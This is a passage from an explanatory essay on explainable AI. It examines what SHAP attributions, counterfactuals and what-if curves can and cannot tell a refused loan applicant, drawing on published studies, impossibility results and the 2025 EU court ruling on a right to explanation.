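*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) draws on psychological studies of how people explain each other's behaviour. Participants in countries such as the United States tended to cite a person's beliefs or character, while those in countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited social roles, norms or circumstances. Asked why a man robbed a bank, the first group might mention his greed and the second his poverty.

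Most explanation methods describe what happened inside the model, which Peters and Carman compare to citing a person's beliefs. They suggest that many users would prefer explanations that refer to something outside the model. In one of their examples, a learning app that recommends an exercise could tell the user "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!", or it could say that the exercise had suited most other users at that level. For the refused applicant, an outside explanation might cite the bank's lending policy, which no attribution would reveal.

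The argument holds only if people explain software the way they explain each other, and they may not. A borrower in any country could reasonably want to know both the policy and the effect of having six accounts. Peters and Carman acknowledge that they have no data on whether people from different cultures respond differently to the two kinds of AI explanation. They also warn against treating everyone in a country as alike.

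A review of 206 user studies published up to July 2022 found no sign in 93.7% of the papers that researchers had considered cultural differences. Of the 107 papers that named participants' countries or regions, 87 had only Western samples and nine had only non-Western ones. The review excluded papers not written in English, so it may have missed some of the studies most likely to include non-Western participants.

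## Does a list of important features answer "why"?

A system that recognises the question "why was I refused?" will probably reply with a feature attribution, as X-Agent and TalkToModel do. The applicant would see a short list, such as "accounts −12, income −5". This list answers a narrower "why" question than most applicants have in mind.

### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP uses a formula from game theory, the *Shapley value*, which divides a team's winnings among the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

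The calculation needs a *reference case* to compare the applicant with. It starts from the reference case, switches one feature after another to the applicant's value, and records how much the score changes at each switch. The change can depend on the order of the switches, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

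Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group *S* of features that excludes feature *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is how far the score moves from the reference score when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in the score from switching feature *i* to the applicant's value after the features in *S* have been switched. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

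Suppose the reference applicant has an income of 4 (40,000) and 3 accounts, and so scores 50. The refused applicant, with an income of 3 and 6 accounts, scores 33. Two features can be switched in two orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 to 45: −5 | 45 to 33: −12 |
| Accounts first | 38 to 33: −5 | 50 to 38: −12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −5 | −12 |

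The contributions add up to −17, the whole gap between the two applicants. The list doesn't show that the gap to the pass mark is only 7. The order makes no difference here because the model adds up a separate term for each feature. Order does matter in models where features interact, and with many features there are so many orders that SHAP has to estimate the average from a sample of them.

Lundberg and Lee favour this formula because it is the only way of dividing up a prediction that has three properties. The contributions add up to the full difference, a feature that is missing from the case gets nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. The formula doesn't determine which difference to divide, so someone still has to choose it.

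### The comparison behind the numbers

The same applicant gets a different list from each reference case:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40,000, 3 accounts | 50 | −5 | −12 |
| Income 40,000, 6 accounts | 38 | −5 | 0 |
| Income 30,000, 3 accounts | 45 | 0 | −12 |
| Income 20,000, 8 accounts | 20 | +5 | +8 |

In the second row, the number of accounts contributes nothing because the reference applicant also has six, even though having six accounts instead of three lowers the applicant's score by 12 points. The reference applicant in the third row could be the approved colleague with the same income. The fourth row compares the applicant with someone who did worse, and every feature counts in the applicant's favour.

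The numbers therefore show why the model gave this score rather than that of the reference case, which serves as the foil. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person asking should choose the reference case deliberately. In one of their examples, a model gives a high-income borrower a 28% chance of defaulting, and the lender refuses the loan. When the borrower is compared with all applicants, income and debt-to-income ratio each contribute 0.00 to that estimate. When the borrower is compared with accepted applicants only, they contribute 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who asks why they were refused presumably wants the second comparison.

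SHAP software commonly averages each feature's contribution over many reference cases drawn from past data, which can hide large effects. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a given hour. The hour of the day contributed only about 3 of them on average, because large positive and negative values cancelled out. Yet it had the largest contribution in over 60% of the comparisons with individual reference cases.

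Methods that use the same Shapley formula can also give different scores because they fill in "missing" features differently. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model hires every man and ignores lifting ability. In the company's data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, even though the model never uses lifting. Knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man, which raises the expected score. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, treats the two features as independent and gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. A third method compares him with all possible applicants, weighted equally, and gives 0.50 to being male and 0 to lifting.

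Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions and note that users rarely see them. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The checklist might improve research papers, but it won't make the reference case visible to a loan applicant.

### Why the sign gives no direction

A seventh account would lower the applicant's score from 33 to 29, but a reader might take the minus sign beside "accounts" to mean that the applicant has too few. One interview participant read a similar list that way.

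A minus sign also doesn't show whether an applicant has too many accounts or too few. A second applicant with the same income but no accounts would also score 33, and comparing them with the first reference applicant would give the same list: accounts −12, income −5. Opening an account would raise their score to 37. The two applicants have the same score and the same explanation, but the first needs fewer accounts to raise their score and the second needs more.

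This happens because a contribution compares the applicant's value with the reference value, while the direction of change depends on how the model behaves close to the applicant's value. In a *linear* model, each extra unit of a feature always has the same effect. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features of such a model are independent, the contribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the average. A user who knows the reference value can therefore work out which direction of change would help. The applicant earns 10,000 less than the reference applicant and loses 5 points for it, so earning more should help.

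That reasoning can fail for accounts even when the user knows the reference. Having four accounts instead of one contributes +4 to the score, so more accounts seem better, but a fifth would lower the score.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general problem. The theorem covers methods that satisfy *completeness* and *linearity*. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average reference prediction. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own term. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the reference to the case.

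Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and has to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output or lower it. Let *p* be the chance that the user is right when it would rise, and *q* the chance that the user is right when it would fall, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves this, with a half for each. The same limit applies to judging whether a small change in the feature has any effect.

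A second bank shows how the proof works. Its formula is

score = 38 + 5 × (income − 4) + 4 × |accounts − 6|

This bank also gives the reference applicant 50 and the refused applicant 33, and its list is the same: accounts −12, income −5. But at this bank, a seventh account raises the refused applicant's score to 37. The applicant cannot tell from the list which bank they are dealing with. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any contribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both.

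The theorem assumes that the reference data include values outside the range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than elsewhere, which is true of neural networks but not of linear models.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases, since the theorem concerns the worst case and real models may behave better than the second bank's absurd formula. For one family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that the sign of the contribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. In almost all the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance, both at predicting whether raising a feature would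 raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods based on the slope at the case itself sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images.

The test of direction was somewhat harsh because it treated a high contribution as a sign that raising the feature would help, regardless of whether its value was above or below the reference. A careful user who knew the reference might do better. That objection doesn't apply to the sensitivity test, which used only the size of the contribution.

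Some defenders respond by changing the method. *VARSHAP* (2025) traces the problem to SHAP's use of values from the whole dataset to fill in missing features, and proposes a more local attribution. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the quantity it is applied to. It also distinguishes attribution from explanations that select a set of features without scoring each one, and describes the second kind as answering "why?"

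The better defence is that the theorem concerns a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues show that an attribution can't reliably predict what would happen if a feature changed, but it can still be a correct account of why two scores differ. To find out what a change would do, they suggest querying the model directly, which can take thousands of evaluations when there are many features to check, but only one for the applicant's question about a seventh account.

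### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can also give different lists for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had encountered this. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicts reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several of the people tested. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where most pairs placed the same word at the same rank for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. There were exceptions, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which agreed closely on images.

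The researchers asked practitioners how they settled such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know.

The methods can disagree and still be correct because they don't all measure the same thing. For the refused applicant, a method that reports slopes would rank income first, like TalkToModel's test of small changes, and would give it a positive value. SHAP, with the first reference applicant, gives income a negative value. The slopes describe the effect of a one-unit increase in each feature, while the Shapley values describe a gap between two people.

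Sarpong and Commey defend attribution on these grounds, and hold that asking which of two explanations is correct usually makes little sense. But Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, point out that if the methods give different answers, they can't all be formal versions of the same everyday idea of "important". A user who asks which features mattered can't tell which idea the answer is based on. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not face conflicting explanations, but they still wouldn't be told what the numbers mean.

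Rankings can also change when the developer retrains the model, even if the method stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of every feature can be both faithful to the model and stable under retraining. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. In a typical credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio could swap places about half the time, solely because of the random numbers used in training. The paper proposes averaging each feature's SHAP importance over about 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

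Caraker and colleagues' result is about global rankings and assumes that training could favour either of the correlated features. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether income drives lending decisions, but less to the refused applicant, because only one model scored the application and SHAP describes that model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP computes its values correctly for each model. They summarise Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem less accurately, as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what users can infer from methods that do.

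### Important to the score but not to the decision

The applicant asked about a refusal, while the attribution explains a score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show how far apart the two can be. Their first example has three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 or 0, and this score:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The system outputs yes for any score of at least 1. A case with all three features scores 22, and the Shapley values for A₁, A₂ and A₃, relative to a case with none of them, are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the largest value, but it can never affect the decision, because it adds nothing when A₁ and A₂ are both absent, and the score is already at least 1 when either is present.

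Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score correctly gives A₃ a weight of 0, and gives A₁ and A₂ 0.5 each. But SHAP gives the same weights for another system Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct, in which a yes requires both A₁ and A₂, whereas in the first system either is enough. In a third system, A₃ still gets 0, even though removing it alone would reverse the decision.

The loan example has a milder version of the problem. Income accounts for 5 of the 17 points, but with the reference applicant's income, the refused applicant would score 38 and still be refused. With the reference applicant's number of accounts, they would score 45 and be approved.

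Fernández-Loría and colleagues also simulated a lender using real loan data. In four refusals they examined, loan amount had the largest weight when each applicant was compared with the average applicant. That weight would not have told any of them whether asking for a smaller loan would be enough to get approved. The team then looked for the features that would reverse each refusal if they matched those of similar applicants who were approved. Loan amount was no longer among them, because similar people had borrowed similar sums, and income became the main reason. So explanations of decisions also depend on whom the applicant is compared with.

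The objection assumes that the user cares about the decision and that the system uses a cut-off. These assumptions hold for the refused applicant, but not for someone whose interest rate rises smoothly with the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues concede that importance methods were never designed to explain decisions. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) partly addresses this by using counterfactuals as the reference cases. The resulting attributions were better than ordinary SHAP at identifying features that would change the decision.

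### Words in a text

When the input is text, the features are usually its words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main ways to compute how much each word contributes to the output. *Occlusion* hides a word and measures how the output changes. Gradient methods estimate the effect of a tiny change in the numbers that represent the word. Other methods replace the word with a plausible alternative.

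Words interact much more than income and accounts do in the example model. Suppose a classifier that scores the mood of a text gives an empty text 0, "not" 0, "good" +1 and "not good" −1. Adding "good" first raises the score by 1, and adding it after "not" lowers the score by 1, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. The Shapley value of "not" is −1. The interface would highlight "not" and leave "good" plain, although the score is negative only when both words are present. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests attributing contributions to groups of features instead. It proves that standard attributions fail on some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can succeed.

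Hiding a word can leave a text unlike any the model has seen. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention and the model's training covered such interventions. For hidden words, this means the model must have seen texts with gaps during training, which many language models haven't.

### Text that a chatbot writes

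A classifier has one output to explain, but a chatbot writes its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Giang Nguyen's *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) examines the consequences for attribution. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely, but if only the prompt can, most goes to "black".

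Nguyen measured this on 120 factual questions, using Integrated Gradients and a fairly small open model. When all earlier tokens were eligible, the model's own words received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%. Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for reading such a result as evidence that the prompt hardly mattered. A developer who wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact might see that the source document received little attribution and wrongly rule it out as a cause. The percentages come from one model and short answers and would surely differ elsewhere. But the ambiguity arises in any model that takes its own output as input, including the strongest current ones.

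Attributions are also harder to check. The usual test is to remove the passages given the most credit and see whether the answer changes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing them has limited effect, because a model can write plausible text from memory. If a chatbot still names the right town after someone deletes the sentence that gives a person's birthplace, it may or may not have used that sentence the first time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds that in some tests, a method that gives higher scores overall also keeps more of the text, which makes it appear more faithful than it is.

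Researchers have also begun to apply SHAP to patterns inside a language model instead of the words it reads. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP scores with what happened when they switched those patterns off or strengthened them. They conclude that measuring a feature's importance correctly and identifying its direction correctly need separate tests, and that agreement between methods can't replace either test. They used GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, but the same distinction separates the −12 from the effect of a seventh account.

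### Questions that attributions answer well

Attributions work best when the question contains a comparison. If an applicant asks, "Why did I score lower than a typical approved applicant?", the typical approved applicant is the reference, and the Shapley values add up to the entire gap between the two scores. The bank could reply, "You scored 17 points lower than an applicant with an income of 40,000 and three accounts. The number of accounts explains 12 of those points, and income explains 5." This reply takes up little more space than a bar chart and is much harder to misread.

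Within a stated comparison, the list also answers two of the four questions from the beginning: which factors mattered most to the score, and whether the number of accounts counted for or against the applicant. It also helps an auditor who wants to know how everything contributed to the 33, if a breakdown relative to some reference is enough.

Auditors can also use attributions to show that a model relies on a feature it should ignore. Merrick and Taly prove that if a method fills in missing features from a fixed set of reference cases, a feature the model never uses always gets a contribution of zero. So if an applicant's postcode, for example, gets a clearly non-zero contribution, the model uses postcodes. A feature the model does use can also get zero, as the number of accounts did when the reference applicant had six. The original form of SHAP doesn't guarantee zero for unused features,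 as the moving company's model shows.

For text, highlighting important words is a reasonable answer to "where should I look?" If a filter blocks someone's message, they can delete the most strongly highlighted word and resubmit the message to see whether it gets through.

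## Do counterfactuals and what-if curves answer "what should I change"?

An applicant who learns that having six accounts lowered their score by 12 points still doesn't know how many to close, or whether a pay rise would work instead. A counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had four accounts. A what-if curve shows the score for every number of accounts. Both can be correct about the model and still be bad advice, because the model contains no information about what the applicant can do or what would happen if they did it.

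### Searching for the smallest change

Developers train a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its outputs are right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this around. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data until the output is the one the person wanted:

arg min over **x**′, max over λ: λ(*f*(**x**′) − *y*′)² + *d*(**x**, **x**′)

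Here **x** is the applicant's real data, **x**′ is a changed version, *f* is the model and *y*′ is the target output. The first term penalises versions that miss the target, and the second penalises versions far from the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the first term, and the program raises it step by step until the output is close enough to *y*′.

For the refused applicant, who has an income of 30,000, six accounts and a score of 33, the target is 40. There are several ways to reach it:

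- With four accounts, the score is 50 − 5 − 4 = 41. (Five accounts would give only 37.)
- With an income of 44,000, it is 50 + 2 − 12 = 40.
- With five accounts and an income of 36,000, it is 50 − 2 − 8 = 40.

A search that allows fractions of an account would look for a score of exactly 40 and propose 4.25 accounts. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They solved it by running the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and keeping the closer result. A bank could do the same with whole numbers of accounts.

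### Which change is smallest?

The answer depends on the distance *d*, which the developer chooses. The table gives the size of each change under four definitions of *d*, with the smallest in bold.

| How the distance is measured | Four accounts | Income of 44,000 | Five accounts and 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes, income in tens of thousands | 2 | **1.4** | 1.6 |
| Sum of changes, income in thousands | **2** | 14 | 7 |
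| Sum of squared changes, income in tens of thousands | 4 | 1.96 | **1.36** |
| Sum of changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread (here 10,000 and 2 accounts) | **1** | 1.4 | 1.1 |

So with the same model, the same applicant can get advice to close two accounts, earn 14,000 more, or do some of each. Squaring the changes favours several small changes over one large one.

Wachter and colleagues suggest the definition in the last row as a sensible first choice. They measure a feature's spread by its *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of people's values from the middle value. This definition tends to change few features, which keeps the explanation short. The choice of definition made a large difference in their law school example, where they asked what would have given each student an exactly average predicted grade. One student had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an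 entrance exam score of 39. With the plain squared distance, the counterfactual lowered the grade-point average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With the recommended distance, it kept the grade-point average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34. For another student, the counterfactual based on squared distance had a grade-point average of −1.6.

Dividing by the spread removes absurd results like that one, but it has little to do with how much effort a change takes. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that one lender's data might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might equate it with $10,000. The two lenders could give the same person different advice. The spread measures how much people differ, and people may differ a great deal in something none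 of them can easily change.

For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals. One way to find them is to start the search from different random points. A bank that shows only the nearest counterfactual is in effect choosing which changes the applicant will consider.

### Why a counterfactual is a poor answer to "why?"

Suppose the bank replies, "With an income of 44,000, you would have been approved." This is true, but the applicant will probably conclude that income was the main problem, even though it lowered the score by only 5 points and the number of accounts lowered it by 12. The search returned income because raising it by 14,000 was the smallest change that would bring the score to 40.

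The reply does answer "why?" in one sense. Wachter and colleagues argue that a fact explains an output if the output would have been different without it, and the refusal depended on the applicant earning less than 44,000. But it depended equally on their having more than four accounts. A counterfactual gives one change that would have made the difference, without ranking it against other such changes or indicating that they exist.

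Leaving a feature out of a counterfactual is therefore no evidence that the feature was irrelevant. This matters most for discrimination. With the recommended distance, the law school counterfactuals for the two black students included changing their race to white, which revealed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. The same model scored the three white students, but their counterfactuals did not change race.

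Those two counterfactuals are useless as advice, and a system designed to give advice would leave them out. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations limited to what is easy to change can hide the fact that a decision depended on something like race, and can lead people to believe that the outcome was under their control. Researchers who design such systems accept that advice on what to change differs from the reasons for a decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, state that the changes they compute do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction.

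American credit law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants which factors counted against them, in practice no more than four. Barocas and colleagues describe official guidance that suggests finding these factors by comparing the applicant with the average applicant, or with the average of those who only just passed. Neither comparison uses the pass mark itself. The notice also doesn't have to say whether a factor was too high or too low, so a lender can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. An applicant who reads "number of accounts" might open another one, even if they already had too many.

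Lists of important features can also fail to help people who want to change a decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls this problem "reasons without recourse", which occurs when a lender names important features but changing them would not lead to approval.

### What a what-if curve adds

*Step 9. Ceteris Paribus*, a teaching page on what-if curves, writes the curve for feature *i* as a function of that feature's value *t*, with asterisks marking the person's real values:

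CP(*t*, *i*, **x**\*) = *f*(*x*₁\*, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁\*, *t*, *x*ᵢ₊₁\*, …, *x*ₚ\*)

For the refused applicant, the income curve is a straight line, 18 + 5*t*, which reaches 40 at an income of 44,000. The accounts curve is 45 − 4|*t* − 3|, which rises to a peak and falls again:

| Accounts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 33 | 37 | 41 | 45 | 41 | 37 | 33 | 29 |

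A single counterfactual would give the applicant one column of this table. The whole curve shows that two, three or four accounts would all be enough, that three would leave the widest margin, and that closing five would lead to another refusal. It also shows that closing accounts would help this applicant and opening them would help someone who has none, which the attribution left unclear.

Curves for individual people are also more informative than average curves. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced the individual curves as an extension of the partial dependence plot, which shows the average relationship across all cases. If another account helped half of a bank's applicants and hurt the other half equally, the average line would be flat, and anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that another account makes no difference.

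What-if curves don't answer "why?" either. The income line is steeper per unit than the accounts line, so someone comparing the slopes would conclude that income mattered more, even though the number of accounts took more points off the applicant's score.

Separate curves also don't show what happens when two things change together. On the curves, the applicant scores 37 with five accounts and 36 with an income of 36,000, and is refused either way. With both changes, the score reaches 40. A careful reader could work this out by adding the gains of 4 and 3 points, because the example model adds up the features' contributions. In a model where features interact, that sum can be wrong.

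### What a person can actually change

"Earn 14,000 more" describes a change in the bank's data, and the applicant has to work out how to bring it about. Barocas and colleagues note that a person could raise their income by changing jobs, asking for a raise or working longer hours. These take different amounts of time and effort, and each may affect other features in the data or other parts of the person's life. Telling someone to stay in a job to get a loan makes little sense if they are about to leave it for better health insurance.

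The counterfactual may also target the wrong outcome. A borrower may want a loan only at a low interest rate, but the smallest change that would get any loan approved may lead to one at a high rate. Unless the lender says that other rates are available, the borrower may assume that this is the only one.

Research on *algorithmic recourse*, meaning ways for people to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, tries to make the advice more practical. Ustun and colleagues replace the search over all possible data with a search over actions:

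minimise cost(**a**; **x**), subject to *f*(**x** + **a**) = +1 and **a** ∈ *A*(**x**)

The action **a** is the change to the person's data, +1 means approval, and *A*(**x**) contains only changes this person could make, which excludes getting younger, losing a doctorate or holding half a credit card. The program lists several options in a table that Ustun and colleagues call a *flipset*. In their invented example, a person with five credit cards and $3,250 of debt could reduce the cards to three, reduce the debt to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

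The method can also prove that no permitted change would work, which is important for an applicant to know. An ordinary counterfactual search that finds no change doesn't prove that none exists. The method's proof holds only for linear models, and only if *A*(**x**) is correct.

General rules about what people can change will often be wrong for a particular person. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) simulated loan applicants who could change their income, savings, loan duration and loan amount, then randomly ruled out some of these changes for each applicant. Their benchmark was an exhaustive search that used the exact effects of the features on one another and was limited to realistic results, meaning profiles at least as common in the data as the applicant's own.

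| Features the applicant can change | Share for whom the search found a way to approval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

The drop is partly due to the strict realism test, although Budde and colleagues found a similar trend without it. A faster method that treated realism as a preference found a counterfactual for 83.6% of applicants who could change one feature, but only about a quarter of its results passed the test. Real people's limits aren't random, so the percentages are a poor guide to any actual bank. But they suggest that many people may be unable to follow advice that looks available to almost everyone.

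Budde and colleagues propose asking people in advance which features they can change and how hard each change would be. Barocas and colleagues argue that a lender can't give good advice without knowing about an applicant's health, family and plans, and that collecting this information would invade the applicant's privacy. This objection is strong if the lender mines social media, but much weaker if it only asks applicants to tick a few boxes.

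Offering more options avoids some of the guesswork, since applicants can choose for themselves, but it also reveals more of the lender's model. Anyone who saw both of the applicant's curves and knew that the model adds its parts could reconstruct the lender's entire formula. Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms will adopt explanations that expose their models this way.

### Features that move together

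Counterfactuals and what-if curves both change some features while keeping the rest fixed, but in practice changing one feature often changes others. A person who moves to a better-paid job also resets their length of employment to zero. Barocas and colleagues show that this person can meet the income target and still be refused, while someone who stays in their job and waits for a raise may need less than the target because their length of employment grows in the meantime. The explanation may not have mentioned length of employment. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a textbook chapter on what-if curves, lists correlated features as a problem for these curves. Parts of a curve may describe combinations of features that rarely occur, where the model has had little data to learn from.

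Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work through a case where ignoring these links makes the advice too demanding. A bank approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. Salary plus five times the balance must reach $225,000, and theirs comes to $200,000. If the balance stays fixed, they need a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The $25,000 raise in the counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

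In other cases the advice doesn't work at all. Moving a rice paddy uphill might improve the predicted yield if nothing else changed, but the air is colder higher up, which could reduce the yield. Karimi and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the easiest *intervention* and working out its effects on other inputs before checking the model's output.

Telling an applicant what to change requires a causal model of how income, savings and everything else affect one another, which banks rarely have. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that without the true causal equations, nobody can guarantee that a recommended change will reverse the decision. It also gives methods for finding actions that are likely to succeed given partial knowledge. An honest reply to the applicant would then be "this will probably be enough",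 which is less satisfying than a precise figure but easier to defend.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors, and an error in one entry need not affect the others. This reasoning works well for an applicant who suspects that the bank has the wrong number of accounts on file. If the true number is four, correcting the record changes nothing else about the applicant, and the counterfactual shows that the correction would reverse the decision. The counterfactual is therefore more reliable for disputing a decision than for planning what to change.

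### Advice that stops working

A feature can predict an outcome without causing it. Perhaps people with six accounts repay less often because some of them are juggling debts. If the applicant closes two accounts and moves the same debt to the other four, the score rises to 41 but the chance of repayment doesn't change. The bank's advice has then helped the applicant get a loan they may not be able to repay.

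If many applicants follow the same advice, it can stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers. Its model favours applicants with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earning a degree builds skills, but applicants can use software to fake daily activity. Once enough rejected applicants do this, activity stops predicting skill and the next version of the model no longer uses it, so people who followed the advice are rejected again.

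König and colleagues tested this with several simulated datasets and one based on real college grades. They retrained each model on data that included people who had followed its advice. For the college model, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from standard counterfactuals. Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse did just as badly, because it is also designed to improve the prediction. When the advice targeted only causes of good grades, the acceptance rate did not fall.

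König and colleagues made the test hard for the standard methods by assuming that changing a symptom always took less effort than changing a cause, and the methods recommended changing the symptom. They also show that advice to change only causes can fail under some conditions. Even so, a lender should suggest only changes that would make the applicant more likely to repay. The bank can't tell from the example formula whether closing accounts is one of them.

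Lenders also retrain their models for reasons unrelated to advice, such as a recession. An applicant who spends a year raising their income to 44,000 may find that the pass mark has moved. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could freeze the model for that person, or promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. This would protect the applicant from changes to the model. The lender would bear the loss if the recommended change raised the applicant's score without making them more likely to repay, which might encourage it to recommend better changes.

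### What European law requires

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since held that there is one.

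*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. After she pursued the matter through the Austrian authorities and courts, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

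In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. However complex the system is, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company also had to explain any difference between the customer's real assessment and the score she had received.

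The judgment also covers explanations that resemble counterfactuals. For profiling of this kind, the Viennese court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This permits such an explanation but doesn't require one, leaves the assessment to the national court, and doesn't specify a method. A what-if curve seems to fit the description at least as well as a counterfactual. A bank that wrote only "with an income of 44,000, you would have been approved" would have a weaker case, because the applicant couldn't tell from this that the bank had used their number of accounts.

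The Court tied the right to explanation to the right to contest the decision, since people can't effectively challenge reasons they don't understand. It did not require companies to tell people how to get a better result next time. An explanation could therefore satisfy the law even if it named only features the applicant can't change, and those features may be the most useful to someone who wants to challenge the decision.

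Companies can't refuse to explain just by citing trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access in such cases. The same article also gives people a separate right to check their data. An applicant who suspects that the bank has recorded six accounts instead of four can ask to see the record without an explanation of the model.

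## Is a chatbot's account of its own answer true?

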